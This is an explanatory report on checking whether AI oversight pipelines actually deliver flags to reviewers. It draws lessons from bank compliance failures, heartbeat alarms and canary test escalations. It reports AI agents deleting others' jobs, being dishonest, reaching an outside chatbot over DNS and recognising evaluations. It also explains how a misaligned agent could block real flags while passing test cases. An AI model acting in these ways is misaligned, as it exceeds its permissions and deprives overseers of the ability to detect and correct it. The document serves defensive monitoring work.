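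An outside agency made the comparison at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018) includes a statement of facts agreed by the bank and AUSTRAC. The bank's new deposit machines labelled cash deposits with one of two codes, and software searched for those codes to produce the reports. In November 2012 the bank introduced a third code to remove an error message that customers saw online, but nobody added the new code to the search.

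Over almost three years, the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time. On August 7, 2015, it sent AUSTRAC a separate suspicious-activity report that mentioned two large deposits. Four days later the agency asked why it had no cash reports for them, and the bank then found the fault. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the missing reports made up about 95% of those due for the machines and covered A$624.7 million. Police were investigating money-laundering syndicates linked to 1,656 of the deposits.

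The software still produced the other 5% of reports, so the flow never stopped. But anyone at the bank who had picked one large machine deposit at random and looked for its report would have had about a 95% chance of finding it missing.

A second fault at the same bank would have been harder to find by counting. In October 2012, staff merged data from two systems, and the field that marked an account as personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. Many monitoring rules depended on that field, so they did not work properly on these accounts. The accounts were in the monitoring platform, so account totals would probably have matched. To detect the fault, the bank would have had to count how many accounts each rule had examined. The bank found the error itself in June 2014 but took until October 2015 to fill in all the blank fields. The court said the number of unmonitored transactions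 "cannot be known" and ordered the bank to pay A$700 million for these and other failures.

Starling, a British app-based bank, checked its customers against an incomplete list. British banks must not serve people under financial sanctions, and the government publishes their names. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling explains that from July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting limited the screening to sanctioned people with British citizenship or residency, who were 39 of the 3,088 people on the government's list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

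For the last seven months of that period, the screening produced no alerts about individual customers. The bank kept no figures on alert volumes and had no formal method for testing the screening. It discovered the problem only when its compliance staff reviewed the whole system in January 2023. After correcting the setting, Starling screened its 3.5 million customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts.

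Starling knew about at least part of this gap by March 2021, when the FCA told the bank that it was checking customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the UK. The FCA also noted that Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of missing someone who had recently moved to the UK. Counting the names in use, 39 out of 3,088, might have shown the bank how large that risk was.

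### Alerts that kept coming

The complete absence of alerts at Starling was at least a clue that something was wrong. In two of three anonymous cases in the FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter for financial firms, other alerts kept arriving, which reassured staff.

Firm A bought software to detect insider dealing, which means trading on information that isn't public. The software raised an alert only if a suspicious trade coincided with both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the software raised no such alerts for more than three years. The firm learned of this when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade that the firm had not reported.

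Firm B wrote its own software to look for insider dealing in corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, the software raised an alert only if the firm had traded the bond on the day its price moved. If a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, there was no alert unless the firm also traded that bond on Wednesday. The mistake made no difference for bonds that traded every day. The software produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA, so the firm believed for several years that it worked. Then an employee on the trading side reported a suspicious case, and compliance staff found that the software had raised no alert about it.

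Firm C gave some clients a direct connection to an exchange. The firm believed that its surveillance software received a daily file of these clients' orders, but for several years the software did not. Orders that the firm handled itself still produced alerts.

Testing does not always cover these faults. In 2023 the FCA examined how nine investment banks tested one type of surveillance model. Most ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on adjusting thresholds, such as how large a price move should trigger an alert, which doesn't reveal a missing feed.

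### Lost alerts and coverage gaps

All the cases so far are coverage gaps except Firm B's, which is a missed detection. Firm A's case and Commonwealth Bank's blank fields count as coverage gaps because the software lacked data its rules needed.

The clearest example of alerts that existed but went unread comes from Coinbase Europe, the Irish subsidiary of a cryptocurrency exchange, which relied on an American sister company to monitor its transactions. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) describes a coverage gap followed by something close to a silent loss. The gap arose because five of the 21 monitoring rules did not work fully. Between April 2021 and April 2022, the software failed to monitor 30,442,437 transactions properly, about 31% of the total. The American company found one of the three underlying faults in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, during a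 review by an outside firm.

The American company ran the transactions through the corrected rules and by the end of August 2022 had identified 184,790 that needed further review. Nobody started reviewing them until at least May 2023, and the review took until March 2025. It led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, some concerning ransomware or child sexual abuse material. The reports reached the authorities between several months and more than three years after the transactions.

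The American company knew it had a backlog of these alerts. The Irish company, which was legally responsible for the monitoring, did not know for months that they existed. It had disclosed a different backlog, caused by rapid growth, to the central bank. It received a document about the faults in February 2023, but its managers did not ask how the faults affected their own company until May, and their updates to the board continued to cover only the disclosed backlog. In October 2023 they told the board that the company had completed its overdue reports, while the review of the 184,790 transactions was still under way.

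Comparing all alerts raised with all alerts reviewed would have revealed the second group, provided the Irish company took the number of alerts raised from the monitoring software and not from its own list of overdue cases. The company paid a fine of about €21.5 million.

Commonwealth Bank also admitted that staff did not review some customers' accounts quickly enough after its software raised alerts about them. The delay was usually two months or less, but in one case it was 18 months. Delayed alerts like these count as silent losses rather than a backlog if no one was tracking the wait.

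Two other recent American penalties are harder to classify. *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury's financial crime unit fined UBS's US brokerage $125 million for largely ignoring a 2018 order to improve its anti-money-laundering controls. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports a larger fine against American Express for alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of potentially illicit activity over about a decade. A failure to "detect and report" could mean that alerts were lost, that they were never raised, or both.

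| Case | Kind of failure | Comparison that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Coverage gap | Orders on each exchange with orders in the surveillance software |
| Metro Bank | Coverage gap | Transactions in the data store with transactions the software accepted |
| Commonwealth Bank, cash reports | Coverage gap | Large cash deposits with reports filed |
| Commonwealth Bank, blank fields | Coverage gap | Accounts held with accounts each rule examined |
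| Starling | Coverage gap | Names on the official list with names used in screening |
| Firm A | Coverage gap | News stories published with news stories received |
| Firm B | Missed detection | Cases that staff reported with alerts raised |
| Firm C | Coverage gap | Clients' orders with orders in the surveillance software |
| Coinbase Europe, five rules | Coverage gap | Transactions processed with transactions each rule checked |
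| Coinbase Europe, later review | Late alerts | Alerts raised with alerts reviewed |

Only the last row uses the equation for flags. The other rows check an earlier step, comparing what happened with what the monitor examined. Lost alerts may be rarer in banks because case-management software keeps an alert until someone closes it. They may also be discovered less often, since a regulator who asks about an unreported trade will find a missing feed more easily than a single missing alert. In either case, an AI operator that reconciles only its flags would miss the kind of failure that banks have reported most.

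### When both counts are wrong

If a fault prevents the monitor from recording a flag, the counts at both ends of the pipeline will match but be too low, as would have happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The operator therefore needs a count from outside the pipeline.

Billing records are one source, because a company that pays for its agents' use of a model receives a record of every request, or at least of the total amount of text. Suppose the provider bills for 2,000,000 requests in a month and the company's log contains 1,940,000. Some of the missing 60,000 may be failed requests that the agents repeated, or requests from the last hours of the month. The rest are agent activity that no monitor could have read.

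A second comparison can then follow the logged requests:

requests logged = read by a monitor + left out by sampling + unexplained.

For this to work, the monitor has to record a result for everything it reads, including "nothing found". Otherwise, a request that the monitor passed as harmless looks the same as one it never received.

As with weekly flag counts, a total can hide one small source that has stopped logging. Separate counts for each team, employee and scaffold would show that the source has a normal bill but an empty log. They would also reveal a case like the unlogged employee at Anthropic, if the company measures model use for each employee.

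A count of raw network traffic is cruder but depends on less of the operator's own software. If all requests to the model pass through one gateway, the gateway can count them whatever settings the agent's scaffold uses. It can't count requests to a model that runs on the same machine as the agent. Encryption may prevent the gateway from telling a dangerous request from a trivial one, but it can count requests without making that distinction.

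The operator has to find out where a second count comes from before relying on it. A billing report calculated from the agents' log will always agree with the log. JPMorgan made a similar mistake when it trusted a source so much that it did not check whether the data had arrived.

Reports from people can serve as another independent list, as they did for Commonwealth Bank and Firm B. If employees report 20 incidents in a year that a monitor should have flagged, and the reviewers' list contains 15 of them, the pipeline missed about a quarter of such incidents. Tracing the other five shows where it missed them. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. It also probably understates the share missed, because employees may notice only the obvious cases, as GovAI pointed out when OpenAI made a similar comparison.

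These comparisons need an owner, as a dead-letter queue does. The owner should explain each missing number in writing, so that a dozen unexplained ones a month don't become routine, as the 97 emails did at Knight Capital.

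## Heartbeats: alarms that sound when a signal stops

A heartbeat is a signal that software sends at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened. If the signal stops arriving, an alarm sounds. This can reveal a broken channel before a monitor has to send an escalation through it. Reconciliation can find a missing flag only after a monitor has raised one, so if a monitor raises three flags a month, its channel can stay broken for weeks before reconciliation can detect the problem.

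A heartbeat is a regular signal that triggers an alarm when it stops. If the channel carrying the signal breaks, the signal stops and the alarm sounds. An ordinary alarm reports a fault by sending a message, which the same fault can also block, as happened with GitLab's rejected backup emails. Engineers also call a heartbeat alarm a dead man's switch. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Dead man's switch*, the name comes from locomotives, where the train stops if the driver collapses and lets go of a handle.

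Whatever receives the heartbeat must track when the next beat is due and have its own way of reaching a person. Many heartbeats fail because nobody has set this up.

### The Watchdog rule

Prometheus is a widely used open-source program that collects measurements from servers and checks them against rules, such as "raise an alert if the disk is 90% full". It passes its alerts to a companion program, Alertmanager, which sends them to people by email, chat or pager. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* reproduces a rule called Watchdog with the condition `vector(1)`. Prometheus raises an alert whenever a rule's expression returns anything, and this one always returns the number 1, so the alert never stops.

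The alert becomes useful in combination with an outside service:

1. Prometheus evaluates the rule and passes the alert to Alertmanager.
2. Alertmanager sends the alert to the outside service. It normally avoids repeating an unchanged alert for hours, so the operator has to set a much shorter interval for this one. In the set-up that Ironflow's *Alerts & Monitoring Scenarios* describes, a beat goes to a service called Healthchecks.io every minute.
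3. The outside service restarts a countdown each time a beat arrives.
4. Something breaks. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a troubleshooting guide, lists a misconfigured Alertmanager, bad credentials, a wrong address and firewalls as likely causes.
5. The beats stop, the countdown runs out, and the outside service emails or texts the operator.

The delay between the last heartbeat and the alarm depends on the receiver's settings. Alertdog, an open-source receiver listed on Ecosyste.ms, checks for a recent heartbeat every two minutes and by default pages someone after five minutes of silence. The page can therefore arrive as late as seven minutes after the last heartbeat.

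Prometheus does not supply the outside service. Without one, the alert fires all day and tells operators nothing useful, and the easiest way to quieten it is to discard its notifications. *Always Firing Alerts*, a documentation page from the database company Yellowbrick, describes Watchdog as a heartbeat that verifies the alerting pipeline, then explains that the standard configuration sends the alert to a null receiver, which notifies nobody. If Prometheus stopped evaluating rules on such a system, Watchdog would disappear from the list of active alerts, and someone would have to check the list and remember that it belonged there. The default is understandable because a vendor can't know which outside service each customer uses, but a customer who reads only the first half of the page may believe that the heartbeat needs no further setup.

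Heartbeats can also keep arriving while real alerts are lost, if the two take different routes. Ironflow's engineers receive ordinary alerts in Slack. If an administrator deleted the Slack app or someone renamed the channel, those alerts would fail, but the heartbeats would still reach Healthchecks.io. To check whether escalations can reach the reviewers' case tool, an operator has to send the heartbeats through that tool too.

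### How many missed beats to allow

A beat can get lost or arrive late on a working channel, so the receiver has to decide how long to wait. Computer scientists study this problem as failure detection. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes detectors by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects programs that are still running.

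If messages can take any length of time, no detector can guarantee that it will catch every dead program and never flag a live one, because a very slow program looks the same as a dead one. Imperfect detectors are still useful. Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of computers can agree on a decision even if their detectors make infinitely many mistakes, provided the mistakes stay within certain limits. Such a detector can report a live program as dead, then withdraw the report when another message from the program arrives. Mistakes matter even less to the operator of an oversight pipeline, since a false report takes somebody only a few minutes to check.

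Those minutes add up if the alarm is too sensitive. Suppose the monitor sends one beat a minute, or 525,600 a year, and the network loses 1% of them at random. The chance of losing *k* particular beats in a row is 0.01^*k*, so the expected number of false alarms a year is about 525,600 × 0.01^*k*.

| Misses in a row before the alarm | Longest wait after the channel breaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
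| 1 | 1 minute | 14 a day |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 53 a year |
| 3 | 3 minutes | One every two years |
| 4 | 4 minutes | One every 190 years |

Each extra minute of waiting before the alarm sounds cuts false alarms by a factor of a hundred. The owner of an alarm that is wrong once a week will soon ignore it. One extra minute hardly matters if reviewers have an hour to decide.

The last column is too optimistic for most real networks, where losses tend to come in bursts. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003) examines this case. If the same 1% of beats is lost in five-minute outages, there are about 1,050 outages a year, or three a day, and each sets off the alarm whether the limit is two misses or three. Raising the limit to six would prevent all of these alarms, but the operator might not want that, because an escalation sent during an outage would also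 fail to get through unless it was retried.

Counting misses in a row also fails when a fault blocks every second beat. Half the flags may be disappearing, but there are never two misses in a row, so the fault never triggers an alarm. Grafana Labs recommends basing the alarm on the share of failed checks instead. Its example goes off when more than 20% of the checks in the last ten minutes have failed, which means three or more at one check a minute. That rule would catch the alternating fault within about six minutes. With 1% of beats lost at random, it would also produce about 17 false alarms a year, compared with one every two years for three misses in a row. An operator could run both rules and send alarms from the more sensitive one to a daily list instead of a pager.

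### The blackout of 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The software that FirstEnergy's control room relied on to sound an alarm when a power line disconnected had stopped working nearly two hours earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software freezes, but the server it runs on keeps working |
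| 14:41 | The server fails, and a backup takes over the frozen software |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too, and support staff start work on the servers |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects, without an alarm |
| 15:08 | Staff restart the server and believe that they have fixed it, but the alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects |
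| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the support staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another line fails, and the blackout starts to spread |

NERC oversees the reliability of North America's grid. Its investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, identifies one cause as follows: "FE [FirstEnergy] had no alarm failure detection system." If the operators had known their alarms were not working, they could have found the 15:05 failure on other displays that still worked. They would also have had reason to believe the neighbouring utilities that phoned about disconnected lines. Instead, one operator dismissed such a report because it did not match what FirstEnergy's own tools showed.

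The operators took about 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software. According to NERC, they would normally have expected scores of routine alarms in that time. Even if "scores" means only 40, that is more than four every ten minutes. If the alarms arrived independently of each other, a working system would have stayed silent for ten minutes only about 1% of the time. The silence was therefore strong evidence of a failure by 14:25, but people busy with other work are bad at noticing that something hasn't happened. Software that timed the wait for the next alarm would have detected the silence.

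FirstEnergy needed a heartbeat that the alarm software itself had to produce, such as a harmless test alarm every minute. The test alarms would have stopped at 14:14, and an alert set to sound after three misses would have gone off by 14:17, 48 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. A heartbeat from the server would not have helped at first, because the server ran normally until 14:41. It would also have resumed after the restart at 15:08, when the diagnostics showed all the expected processes running. Trees had grown into all three lines, so proper trimming would also have prevented this sequence.

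The regional grid coordinator, MISO, lost one of its own tools that day. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the US-Canada task force's interim report, describes a program that normally estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. Shortly after noon it gave a bad result, and an analyst switched off the automatic schedule to look for the cause. The analyst found it, ran the program successfully by hand at 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the schedule back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. An alarm set to sound after three missed runs would have gone off at around 13:15, unless the analyst had muted that as well. Any switch that mutes a heartbeat alarm during repairs should therefore turn itself off after about an hour.

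After its schedule was restored, the program ran again but could not reach a valid result because its data did not show that a line in another utility's area was out of service. It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. A heartbeat sent at the start of each run would have looked normal for most of that time, so the program should send one only after it has produced a usable result.

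### When the watcher fails too

At FirstEnergy, two automatic pages about the failed servers did reach support staff. An outage at PagerDuty, which pages engineers for thousands of companies, shows what can happen when the paging service itself fails.

PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) traces the outages to a feature the company was introducing to record how customers used their access keys. A coding mistake made the feature open a new connection to PagerDuty's central message queue for each request instead of reusing one. At the peak this created 4.2 million extra connections an hour, 84 times the usual number of new ones, and the queue's servers ran out of memory. For 38 minutes PagerDuty rejected events from customers' software, about 95% of them at the worst point. It lost none of the events it had accepted, but about 23% of notifications went out at least five minutes late.

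PagerDuty's public status page received no updates for roughly the first two hours of the incident, because the automatic updates depended on the same internal messaging. Its engineers received 19 urgent pages during the incident, 18 of them about webhooks, and missed important signs that the main interface was failing. Pingoru's *PagerDuty outage prevented Trigger and SLO notifications* (2025) records that some alerts from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, also failed to reach its customers for about an hour and a half.

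A Watchdog alert might not have alerted a customer to PagerDuty's failure. If the heartbeats went directly from Alertmanager to an outside service, they bypassed PagerDuty and kept arriving. The standard text of the Watchdog rule suggests using Dead Man's Snitch, which can page people through PagerDuty when the heartbeats stop. That works well if Prometheus or Alertmanager fails, but if PagerDuty fails too, the warning has to go through a service that is down.

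To monitor the paging service itself, the operator could send each heartbeat to PagerDuty as an event that pages nobody, and have PagerDuty forward it by webhook to a watcher at another company. If heartbeats stop arriving on time, the watcher should call the owner's phone through a different provider. The outage delayed or dropped webhooks for about 100 minutes, so heartbeats would have reached the watcher late or not at all.

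If one program sends notifications to several destinations, a single fault can stop them all. Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* reports a fault of about an hour at Datadog, another monitoring company, that delayed notifications to eleven kinds of destination. An operator who had added Slack as a backup for PagerDuty would have lost both. Datadog later resent most of the delayed notifications, but not the queued pages and Slack messages, which it considered too old to act on. Dropping an old alert is reasonable if the server has already recovered, but an escalation about an agent that deleted other people's jobs still needs a reviewer an hour later, so the operator would have had to find and resend it.

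Keeping the watcher separate from the channel matters more than making the watcher reliable. Suppose the channel is down for four days a year and the watcher is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for about an hour a year. If they run on the same servers, the watcher can be down for the full four days too, however reliable it is at other times. Ideally the two share no cloud provider, network, login system or paging service. The monitored agents should also have no access to the key that authenticates the beats, since an agent with the key could keep sending beats after blocking flags on the same channel.

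### Gray failure

In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs that customers use to detect break-ins, even though the program that collects those logs was running the whole time. The program gathers logs on Microsoft's servers and uploads them to a central store. According to the company's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, a change Microsoft had made to the program could make the uploading part lock up. The rest of the program kept collecting logs and saving them on the local machine. When the space there ran out, it overwrote the oldest entries, which nobody could recover.

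Microsoft detected the problem on September 5, three days after it started, and began periodically restarting the program to release the stored logs, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Logs stayed incomplete until September 19, and for some services until October 3. Customers' alerts based on those logs may not have gone off.

Computer scientists call this condition a gray failure, an idea associated with a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues. Saarland University's *Lecture 5 Failures* explains that the component "appears to be working but is broken", and that not every observer detects the fault. At Microsoft, the log collector's heartbeat would have continued throughout.

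Only a heartbeat that had to pass through the uploading part would have stopped, and even then only on some machines. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) accordingly treats the process that sends a storage server's heartbeat and the process that does its work as separate points of failure.

The lost logs also affected billing, which might have seemed an independent check. Microsoft underbilled customers of one service, which signs software to prove where it came from, because the log volume had dropped. Comparing the bills with the logs would therefore not have revealed the loss. Microsoft said it had informed every customer affected by the log loss, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two who had lost data and heard nothing.

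A similar fault occurred in January 2026 at WatchGuard, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports that a background task supplying data from Microsoft 365 stopped running correctly for more than two days. Only some of the detections based on that data failed, and Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, so customers would still have seen some alerts.

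The Watchdog rule is especially likely to miss gray failures because it is so simple. It needs no data, so it fires even if every measurement has stopped arriving. Real alerts can fail to fire when the labels on two sets of measurements don't match, according to a guide for engineers at GitLab. The guide includes a log entry from November 2018 in which this happened to a rule that was supposed to page someone, at the highest severity, about delays in copying a database. Watchdog compares no labels, so it would have kept firing.

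The same gaps exist in an oversight pipeline.

| Fault | Do the beats stop? |
|---|---|
| The queue or the paging service goes down | Yes, if the beats pass through it |
| A password expires | Yes, if the beats use the same password |
| The monitor runs but receives no transcripts | No, unless it has to read one before each beat |
| The second-stage filter discards real flags | No |
| A wrong setting sends flags to someone who has left | No, unless the beats follow the same setting |
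| The reviewer closes cases unread | No |

Operators can extend a heartbeat to cover more of these faults, but each addition complicates it and gives it more ways to fail when the channel is healthy. Past a certain point, the operator learns more from an occasional test case that resembles a real flag.

### A monitor that flags three times a month

Heartbeats help most on channels that carry little traffic. Suppose a monitor raises three flags a month. If its channel breaks and nobody notices for a month, the operator loses three escalations on average. With one heartbeat a minute and an alarm after three misses, the owner learns of the fault within three minutes, and the chance that a flag is lost in that time is about 1 in 5,000. If the repair then takes four hours, the chance that a flag arrives during the repair is under 2%, and staff know to look for one.

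Each beat can also include the current time, the number of transcripts the monitor has read since the last beat, and the number of the latest flag, which reconciliation needs to detect the loss of the newest flags. If the monitor has read no transcripts for an hour on a working day, the fault is probably upstream of it. The watcher should reject a beat with an old time. At FirstEnergy, paper charts kept scrolling after the computers had locked up, with the pens drawing the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed.

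A 30-day month has 43,200 beats and three flags, so the operator has to count beats and flags separately. The second-stage filter also needs a rule that lets the beats through, so their arrival shows that the filter is running but not how it treats real flags.

One beat a minute may be more than the operator needs. If the rules allow an hour for a decision, the system can send a beat every five minutes and sound an alarm after three misses. This detects a break within 15 minutes and, if 1% of beats are lost at random, gives a false alarm about once in ten years. If the agents hold credentials that could do serious damage in half an hour, the one-minute interval is worth the extra traffic.

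A five-minute heartbeat can't include the reviewer, because nobody will confirm a message that often, but a weekly one could. Every Monday the pipeline could send the reviewer a short report, even if the only news is that the monitor read 48,000 transcripts and flagged none, and ask for a one-line reply. If no reply arrived by noon on Tuesday, the software would contact the reviewer's deputy. Much like the original device on the locomotive, this checks that a person is still there.

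The alarm for missing beats needs testing too. PagerDuty now plans monthly drills of its procedures for major incidents, including the failure of its status page. An operator can run a simpler drill by stopping the beats on purpose, without telling the owner, and timing how long the phone takes to ring. The phone won't ring at all if the beats have been going to a null receiver.

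## Canary escalations: planted test cases followed to the reviewer

A heartbeat can arrive every minute while the second-stage filter discards real flags, or while a wrong setting sends them to someone who has left. To detect these faults, an operator needs a test that the pipeline handles like a real escalation. A canary escalation is a harmless case that staff plant among the real ones and follow until a reviewer decides on it.

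A canary looks like a real flag, follows the same route and ends with a person's decision. Each one takes several minutes of a reviewer's time, so most operators could run only a few a week. Heartbeats can run every minute because they have fixed content and usually travel from one machine to another.

Gregor Hohpe and Bobby Woolf described planting test messages in their 2003 book *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, which covers designs for programs that exchange messages. The *Test Message* page on the book's website explains that heartbeats can miss a fault when a component is still processing messages but garbles everything it sends out. In Hohpe and Woolf's remedy, a generator creates test data, an injector puts it into the stream of ordinary messages, a separator takes the result back out, and a verifier compares it with the expected result.

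WSO2's *Test Message* applies this design to the company's message-routing software. A scheduler creates a test message at set intervals, and the software sends it along the same path as ordinary requests. A filter at the end of the path picks out the reply and prints the outcome. An oversight pipeline also has to trigger an alarm when a canary fails to arrive, because people may not notice a missing line in a printout.

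The separator also needs a way to recognise test messages. Enterprise Integration Patterns recommends using special values in ordinary data, such as order number 999999, only as a last resort, because the same field then has two meanings. In an oversight pipeline, reviewers would also soon learn that 999999 marks a test. It is safer to give each canary an ordinary session number and keep a separate list of the test numbers.

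### Planting a canary

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a flag about deleted cluster jobs would reach a reviewer.

1. A staff member copies the transcript of an old session, changes the names, and edits it so that the agent deletes jobs nobody asked it to touch. The jobs and accounts belong to a dummy project.
2. The staff member enters the session number, the time and the expected decision in a register that reviewers, monitors and agents can't read.
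3. Software writes the transcript to the log at a random time, among real sessions.
4. A timer starts for each stage. For example, the case might have to appear on the reviewers' list within 40 minutes and have a decision within four hours.
5. If the case misses a deadline, an alarm goes to the pipeline's owner by a route that doesn't depend on the pipeline.
6. If the case arrives, a reviewer reads it like any other and records a decision and a reason.
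7. Before anyone acts on the decision, software looks up the session number in the register. If it finds a match, it cancels the action and informs the reviewer that the case was a test.

Without the last step, a reviewer might suspend an engineer's access over something that never happened. But if someone enters a wrong number in the register, the same step will cancel the response to a real escalation. The operator should therefore check that the number of cancelled actions never exceeds the number of canaries planted. If the register is unavailable, staff should treat every case as real.

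A canary tests only the stages after the point where it enters. Anthropic's filter discarded the flags on the two mass deletions by Claude Mythos Preview, but a canary placed in the queue, after the filter, would still have reached the reviewer. A canary written to the log also tests the monitor and the filter, but not the logging. To test that too, staff can run a script that deletes dummy jobs through the agents' usual scaffold.

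Asking a real model to misbehave is less dependable, because the model may recognise the set-up. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The agents must not be able to read or change the register. A misaligned agent that could tell tests from real flags might block only the real flags, and every canary would still reach the reviewer. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that operators should treat the systems that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure, and the same argument applies to the register.

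Canaries with blatant misconduct are better for testing the channel, while subtle ones are better for measuring the filter, which requires many of them. Suppose the channel breaks once a year, so the chance of a break in any given week is about 2%. If a working filter passes a subtle canary only 80% of the time, one missing canary raises the chance that the channel is broken to about 9%. If a working pipeline delivers a blatant canary 99% of the time, its absence raises the chance to 66%.

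### Five transcripts in a day's traffic

The most detailed public account of such a test is one that Anthropic published in April 2026. People wrote five transcripts during an internal red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic inserted them into one day's traffic. Four of the five passed through a second-stage filter.

Anthropic doesn't explain what happened to the fifth transcript. An early version of the monitor had flagged only four of the five, and the later version flagged all of them. If the early version was running on the day of the test, the missing transcript may never have reached the filter. A receipt from each stage would have shown where it was lost.

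The test did not cover Anthropic's other filter, and regular changes to the filters may have made the result out of date. Even for the filter as it was that day, five transcripts are too few to estimate precisely the rate at which transcripts get through. If each transcript independently has the same chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least four of the five do is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, which is 2.5% when *p* is 28.4%. The chance that four or fewer do is 1 − *p*⁵, which is 2.5% when *p* is 99.5%. A true rate outside these limits would make Anthropic's result quite surprising, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%, and adding canaries would narrow it only slowly.

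| Canaries planted | Canaries surfaced | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

An operator who plants one canary a week needs about a year to collect 50. If staff change the filter in July, results from canaries planted before then don't apply to the new version.

The result also depends on what the planted transcripts look like. Anthropic tested the prompt-and-completion monitor, without the filter, on several kinds of misconduct. Unlike the early version of the monitor, the later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

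| Test material | Early monitor flagged | Later monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal transcripts selected for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| A benchmark of hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless activity | 68% | 63% |
| The hard cases with 200,000 harmless tokens both before and after | 5% | 32% |
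| Best attack strategy that a human tester found | About 0% | About 0% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The human tester worked for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitors. Anthropic considers the test with harmless text on both sides less realistic, because in practice the monitor reads a long session several times as it grows.

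The later monitor did better on the synthetic transcripts and slightly worse on the internal ones, although a difference of one transcript out of seven could easily be chance. A team that planted only short, synthetic cases would have concluded that the monitor had become perfect. Canaries should therefore vary in length, and some should hide the misconduct in hours of ordinary work.

Anthropic did not test the whole pipeline on transcripts written to evade it. But during Mythos Preview's deployment, the pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions, along with instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

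### What outsiders have asked for

GovAI argues in a 2026 report on offline monitoring that outsiders can't assess how well such monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. The report's five recommendations amount to a specification for reporting canary tests.

| What GovAI recommends | Anthropic's account of its monitoring in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Sampling rates for internal traffic |
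| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Four of five, for one of two filters |
| Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Several kinds of test for the monitors, five transcripts for the filter |

GovAI points out that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Only the third tests the reviewers, and an operator can get it without extra work from any canary that stays in the pipeline until a reviewer decides on it.

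OpenAI has published response times for at least one real incident, in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to the account that Rein links to, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A canary test that ended when someone opened the case would have covered only the first 18 minutes. Timing the rest would require a drill in which staff stop a dummy agent.

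METR gave a broader judgement in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

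Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's evidence and did not test the pipeline themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but METR states that there were no redactions and that none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

METR expects different terms for future work. Under one useful term, an outside evaluator would write the canaries and keep the register. Nobody at the company would then know which cases were tests, and the company could not quietly omit the ones that went missing.

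### How often to test

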